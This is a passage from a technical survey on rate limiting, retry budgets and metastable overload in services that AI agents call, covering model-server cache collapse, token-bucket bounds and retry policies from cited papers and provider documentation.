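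Such models also run quickly. Alvaro and colleagues can map the two regions in milliseconds, while a load test of a real service may take a day or more. But the simplifications make the models less accurate. When Isaacs and colleagues repeated their simulated failure on Amazon's infrastructure, using a service that did no real work, the service failed in much the same way, but the share of retries in the traffic was 20% higher than in the simulation.

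### Amplified load or a cycle of reactions

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) looks for what all metastable failures have in common, whether or not they involve retries. It represents a system as units of work that flow between queues, and proves that a metastable state requires a feedback cycle, in which the length of some queue depends on its own earlier length. A cycle alone is not enough. Even an ordinary queue has one, because the calls left over from one moment are still there the next.

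In the smallest example, a server handles three requests per round and has room for ten. Requests start to time out when more than four are waiting, and callers can resend up to three per round. The server recovers from a spike of eight requests. After a spike of ten, callers resend three requests each round, replacing the three the server handles, so it stays full forever even if no new requests arrive.

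Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) dispute the load-amplification account in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. They argue that extra load is a symptom, and that the cause is a cycle among components that would each settle down if left alone but disturb one another when they react to a shock.

Their main example has a server that handles 35 requests per time step, a normal load of 30, and a client that resends unanswered requests every four steps. Resending is meant to shorten the client's list of unanswered requests, but it lengthens the server's queue. The server works through its queue in order, but after a long surge, much of the queue consists of copies of requests it has already answered, so this work does little to shorten the client's list. Whether the cycle leads to a lasting failure depends on the order in which the components do their work. If the server handles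 original requests before retries, or the client waits longer after each failure, both the queue and the list can empty at the normal load.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the amplification account does not explain the cause, leads engineers to shed load when a change of order would suffice, and misses failures that do not look like overload. As an example of such a failure, they describe an incident at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept oscillating. Comparing load with capacity would not have predicted the oscillation.

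The objection about remedies is weaker. Huang and colleagues also recommend policy changes, such as a lower cap on retries, and their model includes the capacity lost to wasted work. Serving original requests first also requires the server to recognise retries. An agent's library could label its own retries, but when the framework or the model repeats a call, the library sends it as a new request.

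When setting a budget, the cycle shows which connection between components needs a limit, and the amplification factor then gives at least a cautious starting value for that limit.

### A ten-minute surge on a model server

Agents can also cause a metastable failure without retrying anything. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed 216 recorded agent sessions, with 7,108 model calls, from a benchmark of command-line tasks. An open Qwen model answered the calls on two H100 processors, one for prefill (reading each call's input) and one for decode (producing the answer token by token).

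Since 98% of the input had already appeared in the previous call, the prefill processor cached processed histories and read only the new input. When the cache was full, it discarded the histories that had gone unused the longest.

Sessions started at random times, on average 3.3 a minute. Lu and colleagues doubled that rate for ten minutes, returned it to 3.3, and compared the result with a run that had no surge.

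| | Without a surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Goodput, for sessions that started in the next hour | 138 per hour | 17 per hour |
| Median wait for the first token of an answer | about 0.2 s | about 60 s |
| Share of input found in the cache | 95% | 27% |
| Input processed from scratch, per second | 2,500 tokens | 28,000–35,000 tokens |

Goodput fell by 88% and did not recover before the run ended. After the surge, the server still completed 80% as many calls as in the undisturbed run, but hardly any sessions finished within four times their ideal duration, the limit for counting towards goodput. An operator who watched only completed calls would have seen a much milder problem. After a smaller surge, of 33%, the server recovered within 20 minutes.

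The sessions added by a surge help sustain the overload. Each needs room in the cache for its history, even while its agent waits for a tool. When the histories no longer fit, the server discards some and has to process them again when those sessions make their next calls. Calls become slower, so sessions last longer. New sessions keep starting at the usual rate, so more are open at once and the pressure on the cache rises again. In the hardware runs, the cache remained useful until the combined histories reached about twice its size, when the share of input found there dropped sharply to about 30%.

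The software also made this worse by reserving memory on the decode processor before prefill began, so calls still waiting for prefill held two thirds of that memory. The memory was 97% full, but the processor was producing answers for only half as many calls as in the undisturbed run.

The usual measurements gave little warning. Before the surge, queues were short, plenty of memory was free, and prefill ran at about 8% of its maximum throughput, a utilisation that would look extremely safe in the table for the single-server model. Utilisation was this low because of the cache. Without it, the same sessions needed more than ten times as much processing, enough to fill the server. The two-state condition applies here too, but the processing per call grows instead of the number of calls, so a cap on retries would not have helped. The combined size of all open histories relative to the cache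 was the more informative measurement.

### The balance of arrivals and departures

Lu and colleagues describe the number of open sessions with one equation:

dN/dt = λ − X(N)/K.

N is the number of open sessions, and dN/dt is its rate of change. Sessions start at rate λ and make K calls each on average. When N sessions are open, the server completes calls at rate X(N), so sessions finish at rate X(N)/K.

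While the histories fit in the cache, the rate of completed calls, X(N), rises with the number of open sessions, N. Once they no longer fit, each call takes more work and X(N) falls. The server can therefore complete calls at the same rate with few sessions open or with many.

Suppose three sessions start every minute and each makes 30 calls. With 40 sessions open, the server completes 90 calls a minute, so three sessions finish and the number open holds steady. With 60 open, the cache still works and the server completes 135 calls a minute, so 4.5 sessions finish and the number open falls back towards 40. With 120 open, the cache has failed and the server completes only 60 calls a minute, so two sessions finish while three start, and the number open grows by one a minute. To recover, the server needs fewer than two new sessions a minute, although it could handle three before the cache failed.

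If the open sessions sustain the failure, closing enough of them should end it. Lu and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with a burst of short sessions. When the burst ended, about 110 sessions were open, including 65 from the burst. When the researchers ended those 65 at once, normal service returned within two minutes. When they let the 65 run, the last one took up to 25 minutes to finish, and by then ordinary sessions had accumulated in their place. An hour after the burst, 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions were open as in a run without a burst. This is strong evidence for the proposed loop, because the two runs differed only in whether the burst's sessions continued. Ending sessions could also be an emergency measure, though their owners would lose their work.

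Reducing new arrivals can also work, but the reduction may have to be severe. In simulations of a larger server with one prefill processor, three decode processors and no extra cache, sessions started at 6 a minute before a surge quadrupled the rate for ten minutes. The server then recovered in every run if the rate dropped to 1.2 a minute, but in none if it dropped only to 2.4, even though it could sustain up to about 12 a minute without a surge. Recovery was hard partly because discarded histories did not return to the cache on their own. Even when the open histories shrank to a size that a healthy server handled well, the cache still supplied only about a third of the input.

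Ordinary traffic may contain surges large enough to cause lasting overload. In two sets of production traffic from Alibaba's model service, the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16% to 49%. In the simulations, surges of 25% to 50% were enough to keep a server overloaded after the surge ended if it was already close to its limit, while a server running at half its limit failed only after much larger surges. Longer tool calls increased the risk because histories had to stay in the cache longer between model calls.

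### Basin

Lu and colleagues designed a controller called Basin to keep a server out of this state. It limits the combined size of the histories that open sessions are expected to need, so the limit is an action budget measured in memory.

When a session makes its first call, Basin predicts how long its history will become from the task text and the length of the first input. If the combined predictions for all open sessions leave enough room under a limit, the session starts. Otherwise it waits without taking up any space in the cache. Basin raises the limit when sessions are waiting and the cache is working well, and lowers it when the cache begins to fail. Sessions that have started always run to completion.

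Each session also gets a fixed priority, equal to its arrival time plus its predicted history divided by 30 tokens a second, and the session with the lowest value is served first. A prediction of 60,000 tokens adds 2,000 seconds to the arrival time, and one of 30,000 adds 1,000, so the smaller session goes first if it arrives less than 1,000 seconds after the larger one. No session that arrives more than 2,000 seconds after the larger one can overtake it, however small its prediction, so large sessions are not delayed indefinitely.

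Basin also lets the cache use spare decode memory until the decode processor needs it. If sessions keep arriving faster than the server can finish them and the next session in line has waited 15 minutes, Basin starts rejecting the lowest-priority waiting sessions.

Lu and colleagues tested a simpler prototype on real hardware. It ordered sessions by arrival and counted their current histories instead of predicting future ones. In four surge scenarios on a server with four H200 processors, its goodput was 2.35 to 3.59 times that of the same software with only an enlarged cache. Its goodput was also 1.2 to 1.7 times that of Continuum, an existing scheduler that prioritizes older sessions. The prototype had almost no advantage over Continuum on two H100 processors where decode was the bottleneck, since protecting the cache does little when the cache is not the limit.

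The complete design ran only in simulation, where it completed at least 95% of sessions during surges of three to six times the normal rate and refused at most 2.2%. Its predictions were rough, and perfect ones would have raised goodput by 27% to 35% in three scenarios. The simulator matched the hardware well in most checks but overestimated the goodput of one rival setup by a factor of 2.6, so small simulated differences between systems deserve little weight.

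All the hardware tests used one model and one serving program, and every session was independent of the others. Agents that start sub-agents would complicate the design, because a main agent's history can occupy the cache while its sub-agents wait for permission to start. If enough main agents are waiting this way, the controller may hold back the sessions that have to finish before any memory becomes free.

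## Token buckets and concurrency limits

Basin has to predict how much memory each session will need, but most action budgets use simpler limiters that only count. The token bucket is the most common one for rates and bursts.

### The token bucket

A token bucket holds permits, and each action uses up one. (These "tokens" are unrelated to the word fragments that language models read.) An operator sets the refill rate r, in permits per second, and the size b, the most permits the bucket can hold. The bucket starts full.

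The limiter stores the number of permits, n, and the time of its last update. When a request arrives, it takes two steps:

1. **Update.** Set n to min(b, n + r × seconds since the last update).
2. **Decide.** If n is at least 1, subtract 1 and let the action go ahead. Otherwise refuse the action and leave n unchanged.

Each update calculates how many permits have accumulated, so no background process has to add them. The two stored numbers take 16 bytes per user, according to *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026).

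The table traces a bucket with r = 1 and b = 5.

| Time | Permits after the update | Requests | Allowed | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 s | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 s | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 s | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The bucket would have held nine permits at 12 seconds without its size limit, which restricted the agent's burst after the quiet period to five.

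Some limiters delay an action instead of refusing it. Linux's token bucket filter, which regulates network traffic, holds each packet until the bucket has enough permits (Le Boudec, 2019, *An Introduction to Network Calculus*). Delaying actions is often better for agents because refusals can trigger retries.

### The bound on a burst

A token bucket passes at most rt + b actions in any interval of t seconds, because each action spends one permit and the count never drops below zero. The bucket holds at most b permits at the start of the interval and gains at most rt more, or fewer if it fills up. An agent reaches this limit, rounded down to a whole number, if it finds the bucket full, sends b requests at once and then sends another whenever a permit appears.

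The bucket in the trace passed 13 actions in 12 seconds, below the bound of 17. Over an hour the bound is 3,605, of which the bucket size contributes 5. The refill rate therefore sets the long-run load, and the bucket size sets the largest burst.

Conversely, if an agent never sends more than rt + b requests in any interval of t seconds, the bucket never refuses one. This is because the bucket refuses a request only if the agent has sent more than rt + b requests in the t seconds since the bucket was last full. A developer who knows r and b can therefore work out in advance which traffic will pass.

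### Windows and leaky buckets

A fixed window counts actions in each clock minute and resets the count when the next minute begins. It is easy to build but allows bursts of up to twice the limit around the reset. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, an agent can send 60 just before the minute ends and 60 more just after, so the service receives 120 almost at once.

A sliding window removes this flaw by storing the time of every recent action and counting those in the last 60 seconds. *HiveMind* (2026), a proxy that schedules the calls of concurrent agents, keeps such a window for each model provider. When the count reaches the limit, further requests wait until the oldest entry expires. However, bursts tend to repeat. If agents send 60 requests at once and more are waiting, no more go out for a minute, and then another 60 go out together.

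The name "leaky bucket" refers to two different limiters. In one, each action pours a unit of water into a bucket that leaks at rate r, and the limiter refuses any action that would make it overflow. This limiter admits exactly the same traffic as a token bucket, with the water level equal to the number of missing permits. In the other, requests join a queue that releases one every 1/r seconds. The queue removes bursts completely, but it delays requests even when the service is idle. At one release a second, the last of an agent's 12 parallel reads starts 11 seconds after the first.

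| Limiter, averaging 60 a minute | Most actions almost at once | Most actions in 60 seconds | Memory per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 120 | 120 | 16 bytes |
| Sliding window | 60 | 60 | 480 bytes |
| Token bucket, b = 60 | 60 | about 120 | 16 bytes |
| Token bucket, b = 10 | 10 | about 70 | 16 bytes |
| Leaky queue | 1 | 60 | the waiting requests |

Guan counts 8 bytes per stored timestamp. At that size, a sliding window for a million users with a limit of 100 each needs 800 megabytes, and a token bucket needs 16 megabytes.

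An agent's operator may have to plan calls without knowing which limiter the provider uses. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2026), in *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits*, proved that a plan which respects a sliding window of L calls per minute also passes a token bucket of size L that refills at L per minute. An interval of t seconds fits inside t/60 windows, rounded up, so it contains at most L × (t/60 + 1) calls. This equals the bucket's bound of rt + b, with r = L/60 and b = L. A plan that passes the bucket can still exceed the window's limit, because a full bucket can pass about 2L calls in a minute. Planning for the window is therefore safe with either limiter, but it may leave up to half of the bucket's possible one-minute burst unused.

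### A worst case for many agents

The bound for one agent leads to a bound for a service that many agents share. Cruz (1991), in *A calculus for network delay. I. Network elements in isolation*, derived limits on delay and backlog without probabilistic assumptions. The only assumption about traffic is a cap on how much each sender can send in any interval, which a token bucket enforces.

Suppose agent i has a bucket with rate rᵢ and size bᵢ, and the service completes C actions a second whenever it has work. If the refill rates add up to no more than C, then

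- the backlog never exceeds the sum of the bucket sizes, Σbᵢ;
- in first-come-first-served order, no action takes longer than Σbᵢ/C seconds.

To see why, suppose work is waiting and the service was last idle t seconds ago. Since then, the agents have sent at most Σrᵢ × t + Σbᵢ actions, and the service has completed Ct. Because Σrᵢ is at most C, no more than Σbᵢ actions remain, including any that just arrived. A new action waits only for the work already there, so it finishes within Σbᵢ/C seconds.

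Suppose 20 agents, each with r = 4 and b = 10, share a database that completes 100 requests a second. Their combined rate is 80 requests a second and their combined bucket size is 200, so the backlog stays within 200 requests and every answer arrives within 2 seconds. With a timeout of 5 seconds, waiting in the queue cannot trigger a retry. In the earlier example of a metastable failure, a one-minute surge of 160 calls a second caused lasting overload in a database of this capacity. These buckets would have let through at most 5,000 of its 9,600 calls.

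The M/M/1 formula gives an average wait that grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%, because the model allows random bursts of any length. Cruz's bound stays finite even at 100% because the buckets limit bursts. With 25 such agents, the rates add up to exactly 100, and the longest delay is 2.5 seconds.

The result depends most on C staying constant. If the database slows to 60 requests a second while the agents may still send 80, the backlog can grow by 20 a second and reach 1,200 after a minute. No bucket size prevents this. A short pause in service does less harm. For a service that may lose up to T seconds in each busy period, Le Boudec bounds the backlog at Σbᵢ + T × Σrᵢ and the delay at T + Σbᵢ/C. In the example, a 3-second pause would raise these bounds to 440 requests and a delay of 5 seconds, which equals the timeout, so a longer pause could trigger retries.

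The other assumptions are easier to check:

- Every request passes through a bucket, including people's own traffic and the retries that client libraries add.
- Every action takes the same amount of work, or the buckets measure work instead of actions.
- The service has room to queue Σbᵢ actions.
- For the delay bound, the service handles actions in order of arrival. The backlog bound holds in any order, provided the service never sits idle while work is waiting.

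The bound covers the case where every agent empties a full bucket at once, so it is pessimistic for agents that act independently. But agents can act at the same time, as the 100 agents in *Failure Atlas* did when they retried after the same interval.

Chains of services are harder to analyse, because calls can pile up during a pause in one service and then reach the next as a larger burst. If calls only flow forward, say from a gateway to a model server to a database, delays stay bounded as long as no service receives more than it can handle. If the routes form loops, delays may be unbounded. Le Boudec cites a 2009 proof by Andrews that first-come-first-served queues can grow without limit even when every service is lightly loaded. Placing a delaying token bucket for each agent in front of each service prevents this without increasing the worst-case delay.

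### Concurrency limits

A concurrency limit caps the number of actions in progress. An agent takes a slot before it starts an action and returns the slot when the action ends. By Little's law, a cap of K allows at most K/W actions a second when each action takes W seconds. The table compares a cap of 10 with a fixed rate of 100 actions a second.

| Time per action | Cap of 10: most actions per second | Fixed rate: average number in progress |
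|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 200 | 5 |
| 500 ms | 20 | 50 |
| 5 s | 2 | 500 |

When the service slows down, a concurrency limit reduces traffic in proportion, without anyone having to measure the slowdown or change a setting. With a token bucket's fixed rate, traffic stays the same and unfinished work accumulates.

A cap therefore protects the service when Cruz's bound fails. Suppose the database in the earlier example slows from 100 requests a second to 10. The token buckets still allow 80, so the backlog can grow by 70 a second. A cap of 200 requests in progress across all agents limits the backlog to 200, though each request may then take 20 seconds. The remaining work waits with the agents, where it uses none of the database's memory or connections.

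The same feedback wrongly raises the request rate when a service fails quickly. If a broken database rejects each request in 5 milliseconds, a cap of 10 concurrent requests allows 2,000 requests a second, ten times as many as when the database was healthy. An operator also needs a rate limit to prevent this.

A concurrency cap also has to cover the right group of agents. In the earlier example of a partly open workload, a slowdown raised the number of calls in progress from 4 to 24, although no session ever had more than one. A cap of one call per session would not have prevented this, but a cap of 10 shared by all sessions would have limited the service to 10 calls at a time.

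Slots can be lost if an agent crashes before returning them. Guan's design stores an identifier and a start time for each active request and lets old entries expire. The expiry time must be longer than the longest legitimate action takes, or the limiter will free a slot while the action is still running. The same error occurs if a caller gives up early and returns its slot while the service is still working on the request.

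### Actions of unequal cost

A bucket that requires one permit per action treats a short status check the same as a model call with a 60,000-token history. One remedy is to give each action a weight w and require w permits for it. The proof of the bound still works, but rt + b now limits the total weight of the actions instead of their number. The bucket's capacity must be at least the weight of the heaviest action, or that action can never start.

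When actions use different resources, the limiter needs a separate bucket for each resource, as well as weights. Every request to a model provider takes some work to receive and check, however short it is, while long inputs and outputs mostly occupy the processors that run the model. Suppose the provider can handle 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute. If it merged these limits into one bucket with 8,000 permits a minute, charging each request one permit plus one per 500 tokens, an agent could send nearly 8,000 tiny requests, twice what the provider can handle. With separate buckets, an action starts only if every bucket holds enough permits, and the limiter then charges all of them in one step.

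Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token-bucket system with separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. The lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. An organisation reaches all three limits at once only if its calls average 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, far less than a typical call from a long session. With 60,000 new input tokens per call, it reaches the input limit after 33 calls, less than 1% of its request limit.

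Anthropic does not count input that its servers read from a cache. If only 2,000 of those 60,000 tokens are new since the previous call, the input limit allows 1,000 calls a minute instead of 33. The number of permits a call uses therefore depends on how much computation it needs, and a call whose history has dropped out of the cache uses 30 times as many.

A per-minute limit does not specify the bucket size. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second. A main agent that starts several sub-agents at once could then receive errors despite a low average rate. Anthropic also applies a ramp limit, which allows an organisation's token use in any minute to exceed its recent peak only by a set amount. A sudden surge can therefore cause errors even when usage is below every other limit.

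### Costs unknown in advance

The length of a model's answer isn't known until the model has written it, so the limiter must admit the call based on an estimate and later correct the number of tokens it deducted. Providers do this in different ways.

AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* explains that each request first reserves quota equal to its input plus max_tokens, the longest answer the caller will accept. Bedrock adjusts the reservation while the model writes and returns the unused part at the end. For some models, each output token counts more than once. Consider calls with 10,000 input tokens, a maximum of 30,000 output tokens and actual answers of 1,000. Ten of them fill a quota of 400,000 tokens and block an eleventh, although together they will use only 110,000. Developers can avoid this by setting max_tokens close to what the agent needs. Microsoft's documentation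 for Databricks describes a similar reservation for output tokens.

Anthropic estimates input tokens at the start of a call and corrects the estimate during the call, but counts output tokens only as the model produces them, so a high max_tokens value does not reduce the number of calls that can start. However, calls already in progress can use more tokens than the bucket holds. Suppose every call uses at least its estimate and at most e tokens more, and no more than K calls run at once. Total use in t seconds can then reach rt + b + Ke, because the limiter has not yet counted the excess from the calls in progress. A concurrency limit therefore also limits how far use can exceed a token budget.

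A provider can instead cut answers short. On another Bedrock endpoint, generation stops when the output quota runs out, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*. This enforces the limit strictly but may waste the call, since an agent that receives an incomplete answer will often have to repeat the request.

Token estimates can be far off. When Mortezaagha and Rahgozar ran one small workflow on real services, the models wrote 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as expected. In their simulations, a planner that kept its estimated use within every limit still hit 1.3 rate-limit errors per run, mainly because actual token counts differed from the estimates. A scheduler that ignored the rate limits and always chose the cheapest available model hit 10.5 errors per run.

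### Caps on a whole run

A total cap limits how much one session may use from start to finish. It is equivalent to a token bucket with a refill rate of zero, so the bound rt + b becomes b, however long the session lasts.

A rate limit never ends a session. At one action a second, an agent stuck in a loop can take 86,400 actions a day without exceeding its limit. A total cap of 300 actions would stop that agent after five minutes, but it wouldn't limit the agent's speed. A thousand sessions capped at 300 actions each can together send 300,000 actions as fast as their loops allow, which could overload a service.

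The unit matters too. A cap on turns counts 12 parallel reads as one, and a cap on calls ignores the growing history of a long session. A cap on money accounts for both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the cost of a task as

sum over model calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + sum of tool prices.

A money cap still misses actions that have no price, such as queries to a company's own database, so those need a separate count.

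A limiter that checks the total only after each call can exceed the budget by up to the cost of that call. TokenOps, a cost-control system that Microsoft describes on its engineering blog, checks the maximum cost of each call beforehand. Suppose a session has $0.30 left, and its next call has 50,000 input tokens at $4 per million and up to 10,000 output tokens at $20 per million. The call could cost $0.40, so TokenOps would reduce the maximum output to 5,000 tokens or halt the session. Because halting a legitimate session loses its work, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model or shortens the input earlier, when about 80% of the budget is spent.

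In Microsoft's tests, these controls reduced the average cost of a session from $0.068 to $0.014, and 26 of 27 sessions finished within the cap, compared with 18 without the controls. The tests were small and did not measure whether the cheaper sessions gave equally good answers. Microsoft also found that two agents working on one task could spend twice its budget because each kept its own count. A cap on a whole run therefore needs one shared counter.

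A monthly spending cap is a fixed window one month long, and it covers a whole organisation instead of one session. Anthropic's standard caps run from $500 to $200,000. Once an organisation reaches its cap, all its requests fail until the next month begins or it gets a higher limit, so a few runaway sessions can stop everyone else's work. The error has the same type as an ordinary rate-limit error but does not include a wait time, and a client library that treats the two alike will retry in vain.

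Rate limits and total caps work well together. An agent capped at 300 actions, with a refill rate of one token a second and a bucket of ten, needs at least 290 seconds to use them all. That gives an operator almost five minutes to notice a runaway session and stop it.

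## Retry budgets and abandoned work

A retry budget caps retries as a share of first attempts across many calls. This limits the combined retries from many sessions, which per-session caps do not. Callers can retry freely while few calls fail, but can retry only a small share of calls when most fail.

### How large the budget can be

Suppose new calls arrive at rate λ at a service with capacity μ, and β is the largest permitted ratio of retries to first attempts. The service then receives at most λ first attempts and βλ retries a second. It can clear a backlog only if its capacity exceeds that total:

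λ(1 + β) < μ, which means β < μ/λ − 1.

A cap on retries per call limits load much less tightly than a retry budget. With up to R retries per call, load can reach λ(R + 1) when every attempt fails. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* lists a default of four retries for the Gen AI library in Python, so an outage can multiply that library's traffic by five.

| Capacity used by first attempts | Largest safe β | Load with a 10% budget | Load with three retries per call, all failing |
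|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 55% | 200% |
| 60% | 67% | 66% | 240% |
| 80% | 25% | 88% | 320% |
| 90% | 11% | 99% | 360% |
| 95% | 5% | 105% | 380% |

In the earlier example of a metastable failure, the queue of a database that completes 100 requests a second stayed at 1,000 because the database received 60 new calls a second with three attempts each. With a 10% retry budget, it would receive 66 requests a second and empty its queue in about 30 seconds.

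The condition depends on the service's capacity during the incident. If the database slowed to 50 requests a second, no retry budget could prevent overload, because the first attempts alone would exceed its capacity.

A budget also leaves some calls unanswered that retries could have saved when failures have nothing to do with load. If a quarter of all attempts fail at random, 100 calls produce 25 failures, but a 10% budget permits only ten retries, so about 17 calls fail for good. Allowing up to three retries for every call would have reduced that to fewer than one. A budget therefore suits a service whose ordinary failure rate is well below β.

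Budgets also limit how much layers of software multiply each other's retries. If each of d layers has a budget of β, the amplification factor is at most (1 + β)^d. For five layers, 10% budgets limit the factor to about 1.61, while it can reach 243 if each layer makes up to three attempts.

### Retry rules in common software

*Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book on running reliable services, combines both kinds of limit. A request gets at most three attempts, and a client retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. When a data centre rejects most of its traffic, the first rule alone lets the number of requests nearly triple, but adding the second rule limits the increase to a factor of about 1.1.

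Google's clients also mark each request with the number of earlier attempts. If many of an overloaded server's recent requests are retries, other servers are probably overloaded too, so it returns an error that means "overloaded; don't retry". Only the layer directly above the failing one may retry, and the layers further up pass the error on. In the earlier example of an agent looking up an order, this rule would cut the database's load from 27 requests to three, provided the framework and the model didn't retry after receiving the error.

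Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, from the same book, suggests a simpler budget for a whole process, such as 60 retries a minute.

*Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) says that Finagle, Twitter's library for calls between services, allows retries of 20% of requests plus at least 10 retries a second. Unused retry credits expire after 10 seconds. Linkerd (2019), a proxy that handles traffic between services, documents a budget with the same three numbers.

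The minimum lets clients with little traffic retry at all, but it can defeat the budget when there are many small clients. Suppose 100 agent processes each send 0.6 calls a second. The 20% share allows 12 retries a second across all of them, but the minimum allows 1,000. With N clients and a minimum of m retries a second each, the stability condition becomes

λ(1 + β) + Nm < μ.

If the agents share one proxy and the budget runs there, N is 1 and the minimum adds only 10 retries a second.

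Other libraries tie a client's retries to its successful calls. *Retry*, part of the documentation for gRPC, Google's open-source system for remote calls, gives example settings in which a client starts with 10 tokens for each server. Each failure removes one token, each success adds a tenth of one, and the client pauses retries while it has fewer than five. The token count therefore falls over time when more than one attempt in eleven fails. In a complete outage nothing succeeds, so retries soon stop, whereas a budget based on first attempts would keep allowing its fixed share of retries.

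AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a similar quota, which became the default on November 10, 2026, though not yet in every AWS library. A client starts with 500 tokens and uses 14 to retry after a temporary fault, or 5 after a rate-limit error. A success on the first attempt returns one token, and a successful retry returns the tokens it used. In the long run, this limits failed retries after temporary faults to one for every 14 first-attempt successes, or about 7%.

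This limit is weaker for short sessions because each process starts with its own full bucket, which is enough for 35 such retries. If each session runs in a new process and each call makes up to three attempts, 17 calls can fail all three before the quota blocks a retry. A thousand of these sessions could send 35,000 retries during an outage without any client exceeding its quota.

Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated the same traffic divided among 10, 100 or 1,000 clients. With more clients, the token buckets emptied too slowly, and the results approached those of unrestricted retries. Sharing one token count among the clients would fix this, but they would have to locate and communicate with one another.

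### Backoff, jitter and circuit breakers

Many operators rely on backoff instead of a budget. With exponential backoff, a caller waits longer after each failure, usually twice as long. Jitter makes the wait random so that callers who failed together do not return together. AWS's clients use both:

wait = random number from 0 to 1 × the smaller of 20 seconds and base × 2^n.

Here n is 0 for the first retry. The base is 50 milliseconds for a temporary fault and one second for a rate-limit error.

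Backoff postpones load without reducing it when new calls keep arriving. If callers wait D seconds before each retry, the retries arriving now come from calls that started at least D seconds ago. When calls start at a steady rate and all attempts fail, the retry rate eventually reaches the same level as it would without the wait. At 60 new calls a second and three attempts per call, the load rises to 180 requests a second whether D is one second or one minute, but it takes longer to get there with the longer wait.

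That delay is enough if the overload ends within roughly the time callers are willing to wait (Brooker, 2022, *What is Backoff For?*). In a longer overload, backoff helps only if it also delays new work, as it does when a few workers each make one call at a time. In Brooker's simulations, backoff had almost no effect on amplification with a very large number of clients, but it worked well with a limited number of sequential clients.

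Agents' partly open workloads fall between these cases, so backoff relieves the service only until enough new sessions have accumulated to restore the load.

*ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of switching between model providers, had a bounded number of callers. When the main provider failed, the test sent 100 concurrent requests to a substitute that allowed as few as 15 a minute. Retries every two seconds used up the proxy's network connections and crashed it. After the proxy switched to backoff with jitter, a run of 750 requests finished without a dropped connection.

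A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service when too many fail, and later lets a few through to test whether the service has recovered. It blocks first attempts as well as retries, so it can turn a partial outage into a complete one for the caller. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, also warns that switching between two modes is hard to test and can prolong recovery, and favors a token bucket for limiting retries. In Brooker's simulations, a breaker that blocked only retries tripped too early when traffic was spread over many small clients, because each client estimated the failure rate from only a few calls.

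Retry-After is a field in an error response that specifies how long the caller should wait before retrying. The server can estimate this from its queue, which the caller cannot see. But callers that receive the same wait time will retry together unless the server varies it. Some callers also ignore long waits. For example, OpenAI's Python library gives up when the wait exceeds 120 seconds.

### Switching retries off

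*RetryGuard* (Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning retries off completely during a long overload. Its controller measures the share of requests that a service rejects. If the share stays above a threshold for a set time, the controller disables retries to that service but still lets first attempts through. It enables retries again once the share has stayed below the threshold for long enough.

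The threshold does not need to be exact because retry traffic rises abruptly at the point of overload. Their model generalises the earlier example of a service that rejects excess calls at random. With up to k attempts per call and λ above μ, the share of rejected attempts is

p = (1 − μ/λ)^(1/k).

Google's chapter on cascading failures describes a server that accepts 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100 new calls a second, each attempted up to ten times. The formula gives p = 0.63, and total traffic settles at about 27,000 requests a second, so new calls only 1% above capacity nearly triple the traffic. At 9,900 new calls a second, a server with a reasonably long queue would reject almost nothing.

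Tavori and colleagues tested the controller on an AWS application in which short-lived functions wrote to a database. When traffic rose sharply, AWS added functions immediately but took many minutes to enlarge the database.

| Retry policy | Retries per request | Requests that failed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS legacy | 2.09 | 19.8% | 10.3 |
| AWS standard | 1.08 | 19.4% | 3.3 |
| AWS adaptive | 0.52 | 19.6% | 1.7 |
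| RetryGuard | 0.05 | 18.8% | 1.0 |

The failure rates are nearly equal, so two retries per request prevented almost no failures while the database was full. The retries also kept functions running, and the customer paid for that time. The saving will be smaller for many current users, because AWS has since replaced the legacy policy as the default in several libraries and changed the standard policy.

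In a second test, on a four-service application, the controller cut the peak number of running copies from 616 to 209, and the failure rate fell from 5% to 4%. It disabled retries only for the service that was slow to scale up.

The controller can also act too soon. When it waited less time before switching, it reduced unnecessary retries faster but also blocked useful ones, which raised the failure rate under normal load from 1.0% to 5.3%.

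Two newer designs vary the budget gradually instead of switching retries on and off. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) proposes a budget that shrinks as the measured failure rate rises, and a signal to alert other layers to the overload. *It's Time to Retry*, due to appear in 2027, treats retry capacity as a resource that callers share. Its system, Arolla, uses a token bucket at a proxy to limit retries, tightening the limit as the service degrades, according to *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026). A shared bucket also avoids giving each new session its own full quota.

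### What abandoned calls leave behind

Retries do the most damage when the service keeps working on attempts that callers have abandoned. Cancellation, where the server stops the work when a caller disconnects, seems an obvious remedy. Zhang and Wang tested it on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with three open models on one H100 processor.

Each call had about 12,000 tokens of input. Callers gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, pausing for a random 0.25 to 3 seconds before each retry. The arrival rate started at 0.6 times the engine's capacity, rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 0.6 times for 12 minutes. Zhang and Wang counted a call as delivered if its complete answer arrived within 14 minutes. They counted service as recovered when nearly all new calls again got an answer within 120 seconds and almost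 none were queueing.

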